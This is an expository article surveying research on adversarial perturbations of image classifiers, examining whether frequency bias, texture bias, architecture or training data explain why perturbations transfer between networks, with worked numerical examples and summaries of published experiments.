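# Frequency bias and texture bias as explanations of why adversarial perturbations transfer between image classifiers

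## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and spatial frequency

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps, using numbers (the weights) learned from many labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier return the wrong label. The change can be too faint to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a photograph by altering each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

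An adversarial perturbation computed on one network often fools another, even when the two have different designs or were trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer, and it needs an explanation because the computation doesn't use the second network. One proposal is that different classifiers rely on much the same fine detail, meaning small-scale patterns and surface texture that people barely notice, so a change that disturbs this detail in one classifier also disturbs it in another. Whether that is right depends on the meanings of "small", "transfer" and "fine", which all have exact definitions.

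### Computing a perturbation

Write x for the picture, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that is large when the classifier's answer is far from the correct one. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to drive the loss up, searching for the change d that

maximises L(f(x + d), y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

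The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed in the attack. Two common norms are the max-norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a strip of four pixels, the change (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) has a max-norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 0.2. The change (0.2, 0, 0, 0) has the same Euclidean norm but twice the max-norm, because the whole change is in one pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 16 of the 255 brightness steps gives a Euclidean norm of about 24 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

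To find a good d, attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture: a list, one entry per pixel value, of how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For a small change, the loss goes up by roughly the dot product of the gradient and d, that is, by the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. Under a max-norm limit each pixel contributes most if it moves the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The best single step is then

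d = ε · sign(gradient),

which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. (Under a Euclidean limit the best step points along the gradient itself, so pixels with large gradient entries move further.) They also showed why such faint changes do so much. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this step raises the model's output by εmn. The limit ε stays fixed while n runs into the thousands, and many tiny pushes add up to a large one. A simple linear classifier that confused handwritten 3s and 7s only 1.6 percent of the time made errors on 99 percent of them after a step with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

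Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a single large gradient step can fail to produce an adversarial example. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an attack that takes many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a similar method that usually starts from a random point within the permitted range.

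### Source and target models

An attacker uses the gradients of a source model to compute a perturbation, then tries it on another model, the target. Transfer is the perturbation's success on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many attacks under one protocol, with 1,000 photographs, a max-norm limit of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source. They call the source the "surrogate" and the target the "victim".

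Their targets were convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small grids of weights (filters) across the image, so each filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them, using weights it computes from the patches' content.

Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with the iterated gradient-sign attack fooled that network on 99.6 percent of the pictures, three other convolutional networks on 17.7 to 36.5 percent, and four vision transformers on 7.5 to 15.7 percent. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2 percent but transferred better to all seven other models. It fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 54.6 percent, more than ResNet-50 itself. The extra steps of the iterated attack apparently exploit peculiarities of ResNet-50.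 Refined versions of the gradient attack transfer much better than either. One of them, GRA, fooled the other three convolutional networks on more than 80 percent of pictures and the transformers on 46.3 to 72.9 percent. A transfer rate depends on the attack as well as on the pair of models, so a low rate for one attack is weak evidence that two models have little in common. These rates also count every wrong answer on a perturbed picture, including mistakes the target would make on the clean one.

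### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image. Smooth shading has low spatial frequency and fine detail has high. On the four-pixel strip, the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the lowest frequency because it does not vary at all. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has the highest because it reverses at every pixel, and nothing on a pixel grid can vary faster. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) have a frequency between these two. Each completes one cycle over the strip, and they differ only in where the cycle starts. The Fourier transform measures the frequencies in any four-pixel strip by writing it as a weighted sum of these four patterns, where each weight is the amount of that pattern in the strip.

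A strip made of three parts of the lowest-frequency pattern, (3, 3, 3, 3), and one part of the highest, (1, −1, 1, −1), has the values (4, 2, 4, 2). The energy of a strip is the sum of its squared values. The mixture's energy is 16 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 40, which equals the sum of the two ingredients' energies, 36 and 4. The energies add exactly because multiplying the ingredients pixel by pixel and summing the products gives 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = 0. The same holds for any two different Fourier patterns and for pictures of any size, a result known as Parseval's theorem. A researcher can therefore say that 90 percent of this strip's energy is at the lowest frequency and 10 percent at the highest, and can break down the energy of a perturbation in the same way.

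Energy is also the square of the Euclidean norm. The smooth change (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the fine-grained change (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) are equally large in both the Euclidean norm and the max-norm, so a limit on either norm does not favor the fine-grained change. If an attack still produces mostly fine-grained perturbations, the cause must be the model's gradients or the way the attack uses them.

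Some studies use the cosine transform instead. The Fourier transform treats a picture as if its right edge were joined to its left, so a picture that is bright on one side and dark on the other gains an artificial jump, which adds spurious high frequencies. The cosine transform avoids this jump by treating the picture as if it continued in a mirror image. Its lowest pattern on the strip is again (1, 1, 1, 1). Its highest is about (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38), which still changes sign at every pixel but is weaker at the ends. The two transforms therefore divide energy slightly differently. For example, the cosine transform assigns about 85 percent of the energy in (1, −1, 1, −1) to its top frequency and the rest to a lower one. The difference seldom matters for broad comparisons of fine and coarse detail.

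In a real picture the patterns are ripples with both a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Researchers usually lay the results out on a plane with the lowest frequency in the centre, so the patterns get finer with distance from the centre. To filter a picture, they transform it, set some of the entries to zero and transform back. A low-pass filter keeps the entries near the centre and yields a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter keeps the outer ones and yields faint edges and grain. Applied to the strip (4, 2, 4, 2), a low-pass filter returns (3, 3, 3, 3) and a high-pass filter returns (1, −1, 1, −1). Keeping only a ring of entries isolates a frequency band. Studies choose different cut-offs, so some of the frequencies that one study counts as high may count as low in another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional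 Neural Networks*, separated low from high with a circle of chosen radius, while Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used a square of chosen width.

### The spectrum of natural images

In photographs of the natural world, the power spectrum, which is the energy at each spatial frequency f, falls roughly as 1/f². Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured it on six photographs from England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads. The sample was small, and Field named scenes that should break the rule, such as a field of grass or the night sky, but later measurements on other collections agree. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, report that Ruderman and Bialek found an exponent of 1.81 instead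 of 2 in woodland photographs from New Jersey, and that the exponent barely changed when Ruderman reduced every picture to pure black and white. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 over at least a tenfold range of frequencies.

The usual explanation is that natural scenes have similar statistics at every magnification. Ruderman reproduced the effect with a model image made of opaque shapes, each given a random shade of grey and placed at random so that it partly covers the ones below. The correlations between pixels follow a power law if the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a suitable power law.

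With a 1/f² spectrum, a ripple ten times finer than another has about a hundredth of its power. But fine ripples are more numerous, because the number of entries on the frequency plane between f and 2f grows as f². This cancels the fall in power, so each doubling of frequency contains about the same total energy, as Field found in the six photographs. A perturbation with equal energy at every entry, like random noise, has three quarters of its energy in the top doubling, because three quarters of the entries within any circle lie beyond half its radius. Such a perturbation is therefore much finer-grained than the image it is added to, although it favours no frequency. Yin and colleagues accordingly use "high" and "low" relative to natural images.

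### Texture and shape

Texture is small-scale surface pattern, such as fur, bark or brickwork, while shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts. A model has a texture bias if it tends to classify by texture when texture and shape disagree. Experimenters test this with cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Texture and shape correspond only loosely to high and low spatial frequencies. A crisp outline needs high frequencies, and a coarse texture, such as a zebra's stripes seen from nearby, has much of its energy at lower frequencies. Batterman and Woodward quote Ruderman's point that an object is one connected thing in space but is spread over many frequency bands in the Fourier transform. Evidence about texture bias is therefore not automatically evidence about frequency bias, which is a model's tendency to rely more on, or be more sensitive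 to, some spatial frequencies than others.

### Three claims

The explanation of transfer by fine detail bundles together three claims:

1. Adversarial perturbations concentrate in high frequencies, or act mainly on texture.
2. Different models are sensitive to the same high-frequency or textural patterns.
3. This shared sensitivity is what makes perturbations transfer.

The claim that adversarial perturbations are concentrated in high frequencies is ambiguous unless it specifies a baseline. A perturbation may have a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a natural image does, but no larger a share than random noise.

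Two models can be sensitive to the same frequency band without being fooled by the same perturbations. Suppose one model's loss rises when a four-pixel strip moves towards (1, −1, 1, −1), and another's rises when the strip moves towards (−1, 1, −1, 1). Their sensitivities have identical spectra, but the dot product of the two patterns is −4, so a small step that raises one model's loss lowers the other's. For a perturbation to transfer, the models must respond to the same patterns, in the same places and with the same sign, and a plot of sensitivity against frequency cannot show whether they do.

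The causal claim can be false even if the other two are true. Two models might both be sensitive to fine detail, yet the low-frequency part of a perturbation might fool both while the high-frequency part fools only the source model. The direct way to check is to filter the perturbation by frequency and test which band still fools the target model.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't involve frequency: networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation in a direction that causes errors in one causes errors in the rest. They computed perturbations of handwritten digits on a deep network and passed the perturbed digits to a simple linear classifier. When both models erred, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored examples and is far from linear,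 agreed with the deep network in 54.3 percent of such cases. This supports the idea that models learn similar functions, at least on digits, but doesn't show whether the similarity lies in fine detail, coarse structure or both. The frequency explanation is more specific, so it needs further evidence.

### Two candidate origins

If models share a sensitivity to fine detail, they may get it from their training data. On this view, natural images contain fine patterns that correlate with the labels, and any model trained for accuracy will learn them. Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed this hypothesis for high frequencies in particular. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues more generally that models trained on samples from the same source learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but that a very small change can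 reverse. If the data are responsible for the sensitivity, convolutional networks and vision transformers should both show it, perturbations should transfer between them, and removing the correlation between fine detail and labels from the training images should weaken both the sensitivity and the transfer that depends on it.

The other candidate is architecture. Small filters, and the operations that shrink an image between layers, may make some frequencies easier for a convolutional network to use than others, whatever images it learns from. This would be an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer one solution among the many that fit its training data. If architecture is the cause, convolutional networks should share sensitivities even when they learn from quite different data, and perturbations should transfer better within a family of architectures than between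 families. Changing the filter size or the shrinking operations should also shift the sensitive frequency band, even if the data stay the same.

The data and the architecture can also work together. The data supply usable patterns at many frequencies, and the architecture determines which of them a network learns first or weighs most heavily. Batterman and Woodward similarly argue that a built-in preference for smooth functions does not by itself explain why networks succeed on new pictures, because the preference helps only if the pictures are in fact smooth. By the same reasoning, an architecture that favours fine detail will produce accurate classifiers with a shared weakness only where fine detail predicts the label.

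Ordinary transfer rates cannot separate the influence of architecture from that of training data. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, the iterated attack transferred better to other convolutional networks than to transformers, as the architectural account predicts. But the perturbations did transfer between the two families, and those from a refined attack did so often, as one would expect if the training data also mattered. Separating the two influences requires experiments that vary either the architecture or the training images while holding the other fixed, and that check which frequencies the perturbation uses in each case.

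## Measuring which frequencies a perturbation uses

When researchers write that a classifier or an attack "uses" high frequencies, they may mean any of three quantities:

1. Energy: the share of a perturbation's energy at each frequency.
2. Sensitivity: how far the model's output moves per unit of change in each frequency band.
3. Usefulness: how much each band helps the model classify clean pictures.

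These can rank the bands differently. Suppose a linear classifier measures how much of each of 21 waves a picture contains, multiplies each amount by a weight and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. One wave has a low frequency, four have middle frequencies and sixteen have high ones, since there are more waves at finer scales.

| Band | Number of waves | Weight of each wave | Amount of each wave in a typical cat picture | Contribution to the cat's total | Share of the attack's energy |
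|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 1% |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 36% |
| High | 16 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 63% |

The low band is the most useful, since it supplies 30 of the 62 points in the cat's total. The classifier is most sensitive to the middle waves, because changing any of them by one unit moves the total by 3. But the best attack under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm changes every wave in proportion to its weight, and most of its energy goes into the high band because that band has the most waves.

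Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a unit of change. If an attacker may spread the unit over all the waves in a band, the total changes by up to 1 in the low band, 6 in the middle band and 8 in the high band, so the high band is now the most sensitive. A method that tests single waves can therefore disagree with one that tests whole bands, even on the same network.

Real networks show a similar split. Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured usefulness with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here the players were the frequencies in a picture. Each one's credit was the average change in the network's score for the correct class when the experimenters restored that frequency to a picture that lacked a random set of others. They tested a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of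 ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. On clean pictures the low frequencies earned clearly positive credit and the high ones almost none. On adversarial pictures the high frequencies had strongly negative values. The network relied mainly on low frequencies but was more vulnerable at high ones. (The values are averages over the components at each frequency, so small ones can still add up where components are numerous.)

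### Perturbation spectra and the choice of baseline

To measure energy, researchers compute a perturbation for each of many test pictures, transform it, take the magnitude of every entry and average the magnitudes over the pictures. They have to take magnitudes first because the ripples lie in different places in different perturbations and would otherwise largely cancel. Many studies keep only the perturbations that changed the model's answer.

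Yin and colleagues measured the frequencies of PGD perturbations in 2019. They described the perturbations of a normally trained network as uniformly distributed over frequency, and also as more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are. Both are right, because a flat spectrum has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph's does. In an image 32 pixels wide, the highest frequencies, from 8 to 16 cycles per image, hold about 75 percent of the energy of a perturbation with a flat spectrum, three times their share in a photograph.

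A perturbation should be compared with natural images to test whether it is finer-grained than the picture it alters, and with noise to test whether the attack favours fine detail. *SRAP* (2026), which studies perturbations that protect photographs of faces against face-swapping software, refines the noise comparison by shuffling the pixels of each perturbation, preserving their values but destroying their arrangement.

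A frequency band's share of the energy can mean little without a baseline. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that 89 to 95 percent of the gradient energy lies in the middle-to-high band for four image encoders from CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions. But if a low band covers the inner third of the frequency range, it contains only a ninth of the spectrum's entries, so a flat spectrum would have 89 percent of its energy outside that band.

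The same problem affects one-dimensional plots, which reduce the frequency plane to a curve by combining the entries in each ring around the centre. For random noise, adding up the energies in each ring gives a rising curve, because outer rings have more entries, while averaging them gives a flat curve. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that perturbation energy rose towards high frequencies in eleven ResNet-18 networks trained on 50 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They describe their calculation once as summing and once as averaging, so the rise alone does not show that the perturbations are finer-grained than noise. Comparing the curves of different networks avoids this problem, because the rings are the same for all of them.

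A spectrum of magnitudes also omits the positions of the ripples, so two changes with the same spectrum can affect a network quite differently. Yin and colleagues trained a network on pictures with added random noise whose average spectrum matched that of simulated fog. The training reduced the network's accuracy on pictures with the heaviest fog from 74 to 46 percent.

### Adding one wave at a time

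A Fourier heat map measures a network's sensitivity to each frequency without using gradients. The experimenter adds a wave of one frequency and a fixed size to a batch of pictures and records how often the network misclassifies a picture or changes its prediction. The experimenter repeats this for every frequency, then colours each point of the frequency plane by the result.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had a mathematical reason to test single waves. Sliding a filter across a picture changes the strength and position of a wave but not its frequency. So if a network were purely a stack of linear convolutions whose edges wrap around, the input change it amplified most would be a single wave in some mixture of colours. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so the argument doesn't prove that they amplify single waves most.

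The experiments bore it out. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm limit of 10/255, the most damaging wave for each of four convolutional networks changed between 50.7 and 82.3 percent of answers. Random noise within the same limit changed 5.0 to 8.1 percent, and turning up a single pixel to full brightness changed almost none. A fully connected network, which has no sliding filters, lacked such weak spots on most datasets. On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used one wave for every picture and all four networks:

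| Change to the picture | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, limit 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| The shared wave, limit 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Random noise, limit 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| The shared wave, limit 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

The four networks clearly share a weakness, but this is not quite transfer, because the experimenters chose the wave by averaging the heat maps of all four and so had already tested the target networks.

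On ImageNet, middle-frequency waves were the most damaging, and the networks were fairly robust to the highest frequencies. On the smaller datasets, fast-gradient-sign perturbations had most of their energy at the frequencies to which the heat maps showed the networks were sensitive. Tsuzuku and Sato concluded that adversarial perturbations are not necessarily high-frequency.

At first sight the maps that Yin and colleagues published in 2019 tell against this. They tested a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with waves of Euclidean norm 4, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with waves of norm 15.7. Both networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. But the main ImageNet map covers only the central 63 by 63 entries of the plane, which stop at 31 cycles per image along each axis. A 224-pixel picture can hold 112. The outer edge of that map is in the middle of the full range, where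 Tsuzuku and Sato also found high sensitivity. (Readers who compare the two papers should also know that Tsuzuku and Sato's plots have the highest frequency in the centre and Yin and colleagues' have the lowest.)

Heat maps use large changes to the image. In the CIFAR-10 maps of Yin and colleagues, pixel values typically change by at least 18 of the 255 brightness steps, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to 8. Each test also adds only one wave, so it cannot measure the combined damage from the many weak waves that make up an adversarial perturbation.

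### Transforming the gradient

The gradient gives the sensitivity to small changes at every frequency in one calculation. Suppose the gradient of the loss on a four-pixel strip is (3, 1, 3, 1). Adding a small amount t of the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) raises the loss by t(3 − 1 + 3 − 1) = 4t, and adding the same amount of (1, 1, 1, 1) raises it by 8t. The Fourier transform of the gradient computes these sums of products. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved in general that, for a version of the transform that preserves energy, the transform of the gradient is the gradient with respect to the amount of each wave in the image.

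To compute their measure, Fourier sensitivity, they average the gradient over the three colour channels, take its Fourier transform, square the magnitudes and add them up within each ring. They then divide by the total, leaving out the zero frequency, and average over 1,000 pictures. This gives each ring's share of the squared sensitivity, so bands with many waves tend to have larger shares, as they did for the attack's energy in the cat-and-dog example. Averaging the colours first also cancels opposing gradients in different channels.

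A ResNet-50 was most sensitive to high frequencies when trained on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies when trained on SVHN, a set of 32-pixel photographs of house numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle, although this varied with the design. InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer to middle and high ones.

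Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that the spectra of PGD perturbations closely matched the Fourier sensitivity of the attacked network, as expected, because PGD follows the gradient. They then changed this sensitivity by penalizing gradient energy outside a chosen frequency band during training. When they trained a network to be sensitive mainly to middle frequencies, the perturbations computed on it also shifted to middle frequencies. The spectrum of a perturbation therefore depends largely on the network, and no single spectrum is typical of adversarial perturbations.

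Attacks with a max-norm limit add a complication, because they use only the sign of each gradient entry. Take the eight-pixel gradient

(8, 8, 8, 8, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

Less than a hundredth of one percent of its energy is at the highest frequency. Its signs are

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1),

and a quarter of their energy is at the highest frequency. The sign operation has raised a faint, fine ripple to the same strength as everything else. Even without such a ripple, it turns smooth waves into square ones, whose sharp edges contain higher frequencies. A max-norm perturbation can thus be finer-grained than the network's sensitivity. How much this matters in practice varies. Shao and colleagues obtained very similar spectra from PGD under both norms and from the fast gradient sign method, so the sign operation cannot account for the general shape of their curves.

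### Searching within a band

Spectra show where an unrestricted attack puts its energy, but a band with little of that energy may still be dangerous. To find out, researchers confine the attack to the band. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, modified PGD for this purpose. At each step they:

1. compute the gradient and take its cosine transform;
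2. set every entry outside the chosen band to zero;
3. transform back to pixels;
4. take a step along the result, using its signs under a max-norm limit or rescaling it under a Euclidean one.

The Euclidean version stays within the band. The max-norm version does not, because the sign operation comes after the filter.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, built a similar attack with the Fourier transform, and warn that the leakage often has large effects. They also offer a version that fixes the average size of each step and needs no signs. With the max-norm version, they attacked an ImageNet network that classified about 73 percent of clean pictures correctly. Attacks within 0 to 15 cycles per image reduced its accuracy to 17.5 percent, those within 15 to 30 to 4.8 percent, and those within 75 to 90 to 3.0 percent.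 The band from 75 to 90 has eleven times as many entries as the one from 0 to 15, which gives the attack far more values to change, so the lower accuracy does not by itself show that fine bands are more dangerous.

The experiment also showed that the network was vulnerable in a frequency band that was nearly useless to it on its own. A perturbation in the frequencies from 75 to 90 could overturn almost every correct answer, although the network classified only 0.2 percent of clean pictures correctly when they contained only those frequencies.

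Filtering a finished perturbation measures which frequencies in an unrestricted attack do the damage, whereas confining an attack to a frequency band measures how much damage is possible within that band. The results can differ because an unrestricted attack may not fully exploit a band if other frequencies are more effective.

Both tests fix the size of the perturbation and count errors. Another test measures the margin in each frequency band, which is the size of the smallest change using only that band's waves that alters the model's answer. A smaller margin means the model is more sensitive to that band. In the cat-and-dog example, an attacker has to reduce the cat's total from 62 to 0, which takes a change of 62 units in the low band, about 10 in the middle band and about 8 in the high band.

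Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured margins with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear near the image, moves to the nearest point where the class would change under that approximation, and repeats until the network's answer changes. They restricted the search to one small set of cosine patterns at a time, from coarse to fine. The sets were the same size, so the larger number of fine patterns gave high frequencies no advantage. Their ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while margins on CIFAR-10 were nearly equal across frequencies.

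### "High" at 32 and at 224 pixels

The finest wave that fits along one side of a 32-pixel image has 16 cycles, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. In a 224-pixel image, a wave with 16 cycles takes 14 pixels per cycle, which is fairly coarse. If a dog fills both images, though, the wave corresponds to the same level of detail on the dog. Krishnamachari and colleagues divide each dataset's frequency range into equal thirds, so their low band ends at about 5 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 and about 37 on ImageNet. The highest frequency on CIFAR-10, 16 cycles per image, therefore falls in the low band on ImageNet.

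Maiya and colleagues number the 64 patterns of an 8-by-8-pixel block and call the last 31 high-frequency. This definition depends on distance in pixels, regardless of image size. The coarsest varying pattern completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, which amounts to 2 cycles across an image 32 pixels wide and 14 across one 224 pixels wide.

Image size also affects the natural-image baseline. A 224-pixel picture has almost seven doublings of frequency between 1 and 112 cycles per image, so a 1/f² photograph has about 15 percent of its energy in the top doubling. A flat perturbation still has about 75 percent there, so its share is now five times the photograph's instead of three times, even though the perturbation is equally flat.

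Frequency measurements are hard to compare between datasets whose images differ in resolution. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The content of the images may explain the difference, but "high" frequencies also correspond to much finer detail in ImageNet images than in CIFAR-10 images.

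### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

For normally trained networks, the perturbations that standard attacks find are usually finer-grained than photographs. On small pictures, the high-frequency part of the perturbation also causes most of the accuracy loss in convolutional networks. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed unrestricted perturbations on CIFAR-10 and then low-pass filtered both the clean and the adversarial pictures. When only the lowest frequencies remained, four convolutional networks were about equally accurate on both. As they included higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial pictures rose to about 40 percent and then fell to zero, while accuracy on the clean ones kept improving. Vision transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean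 and adversarial accuracy at low frequencies.

Adversarial perturbations are not high-frequency by nature. Attacks confined to low frequencies also succeed, both against classifiers and against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that low-band, high-band and unrestricted PGD were all highly effective against the latter. On ImageNet, heat maps and gradients show the greatest sensitivity at middle frequencies, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, using equal-sized sets, found it lower still. Yin and colleagues found that after adversarial training (training on perturbed pictures), perturbations had spectra like those of natural images. Maiya and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the dataset.

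A network's reliance on high frequencies also does not fully explain why it is vulnerable. Shao and colleagues studied a group of networks, some of which had learned to imitate activity in the human visual system. The more robust networks in the group had perturbations with less energy between 56 and 112 cycles per image. However, when the researchers trained other networks to rely on low frequencies, their perturbations' spectra shifted much further, but robustness improved only modestly.

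The evidence supports only the relative claim that standard perturbations of normally trained networks have a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do. The corresponding claim about texture remains open because none of these methods distinguishes surface pattern from the fine detail of an outline.

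## Predictive high-frequency detail in natural images

The data-side explanation attributes transfer to the fine detail in photographs, which helps predict the label and varies little from one picture to the next. Training on such pictures favors large weights on fine detail, which make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. This argument doesn't depend on convolutions or multiple layers, so it is easiest to follow in a linear classifier.

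### Class difference divided by variance

Let x be one measurement of a picture, such as the amount of one wave in it. Among cats x averages Δ/2 and among dogs −Δ/2, so the classes differ by Δ on average. Within each class x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with variance v. The evidence for "cat" in a particular value of x is the logarithm of how much likelier that value is among cats than among dogs:

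log [p(x | cat) / p(x | dog)] = [(x + Δ/2)² − (x − Δ/2)²] / 2v = (Δ/v) x.

When a picture supplies many measurements that vary independently within each class, their evidence adds up. If cats and dogs are equally common, the most accurate classifier therefore multiplies each measurement by Δ/v, adds the results and answers "cat" when the total is positive. The best weight is the class difference divided by the variance. (The amounts of different waves in photographs are nearly uncorrelated, so treating them as independent is a fair first approximation.)

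Suppose a low-frequency wave has a class difference of 2 and a variance of 100, and a high-frequency wave has a class difference of 0.05 and a variance of 0.01. Dividing class difference by variance gives weights of 0.02 and 5. The high-frequency wave also predicts the class better, because accuracy depends on the class difference divided by the standard deviation. That ratio is 2/10 = 0.2 for the low-frequency wave and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for the high-frequency wave. A classifier using only the low-frequency wave is right 54 percent of the time, and one using only the high-frequency wave is right 60 percent of the time.

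An average cat scores 0.02 × 1 + 5 × 0.025 = 0.145. An attacker can reduce that score to zero by lowering the fine wave by 0.029, which is less than a third of its standard deviation. The attacker would have to lower the coarse wave by 7.25 to get the same result.

Other ways of choosing the weights produce classifiers that are somewhat less accurate but harder to fool. A nearest-centroid classifier assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is closer, which is equivalent to using Δ as the weight and ignoring the variance. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, has roughly the same effect as adding a constant to every variance.

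| Rule for the weights | Weight of coarse wave | Weight of fine wave | Accuracy | Smallest change that cancels an average cat's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ/v | 0.02 | 5 | 60.6% | 0.029 |
| Δ/(v + 1) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 54.2% | 0.39 |
| Δ (nearest centroid) | 2 | 0.05 | 54.0% | 1.0 |

Whether real photographs behave like this depends on how fast the class difference shrinks with frequency. In a 1/f² spectrum, a wave with ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the variance. If its class difference is a tenth as large, it predicts the class equally well and gets ten times the weight. If the difference is a hundredth as large, the two waves get equal weights, and if it is even smaller, the lower-frequency wave gets more weight. Camera noise adds variance at every frequency, which also lowers the weights of the faintest waves.

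Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, measured linear features of this kind on the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. When an attack can change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, a feature's usefulness is its ordinary correlation with the label minus ε/s, where s is the feature's standard deviation. Features with low variance therefore lose their usefulness fastest as ε grows. Individual high-frequency features were less robust than low-frequency ones, as the formula predicts, but they were also less useful, so the example above overstates how useful the fine wave is.

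Many weak waves can together make a strong predictor. If the fine wave's class difference is reduced from 0.05 to 0.01, the wave alone is right only 52 percent of the time, less often than the coarse wave. Its weight is still 1, fifty times the coarse wave's. Together, a hundred independent waves like it are right 69 percent of the time, and an attacker can cancel an average cat's score from them by moving each wave by 0.005. Goh similarly added up all the real features below a chosen level of robustness, and the combination was useful and non-robust.

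### Predictive detail or overfitting

A classifier can also put large weights on fine detail by mistake. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that because pictures barely differ along a low-variance direction, a classifier's boundary can tilt towards that direction and come very close to the pictures with little effect on accuracy. They attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, where the classifier has fitted accidents of its training pictures, and recommend more regularisation.

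Their experiments used linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With strong regularisation, the classifier approached the nearest-centroid rule. With very weak regularisation, the boundary tilted, and small perturbations could cross it. For a classifier with a 2.7 percent error rate, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, and had to be plainly visible to change the classification. Enlarging the images from 28 to 200 pixels a side did not make these perturbations any fainter. A linear classifier therefore does not always favour fine detail, and a large number of pixels does not by itself make it vulnerable to faint changes.

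Transfer helps distinguish features that predict the label from features learned by overfitting. The class difference and the variance belong to the distribution the pictures come from, so two linear classifiers trained on separate samples should learn nearly the same weights, with the same signs. With 5,000 pictures per class, sampling error changes the fine wave's weight of 5 by only about 0.2. If the fine wave did not predict the label, sampling error would still give it a weight of about 0.2, but the sign would be random in each sample. A perturbation that exploited this accidental weight in one classifier would help the other as often as it harmed it.

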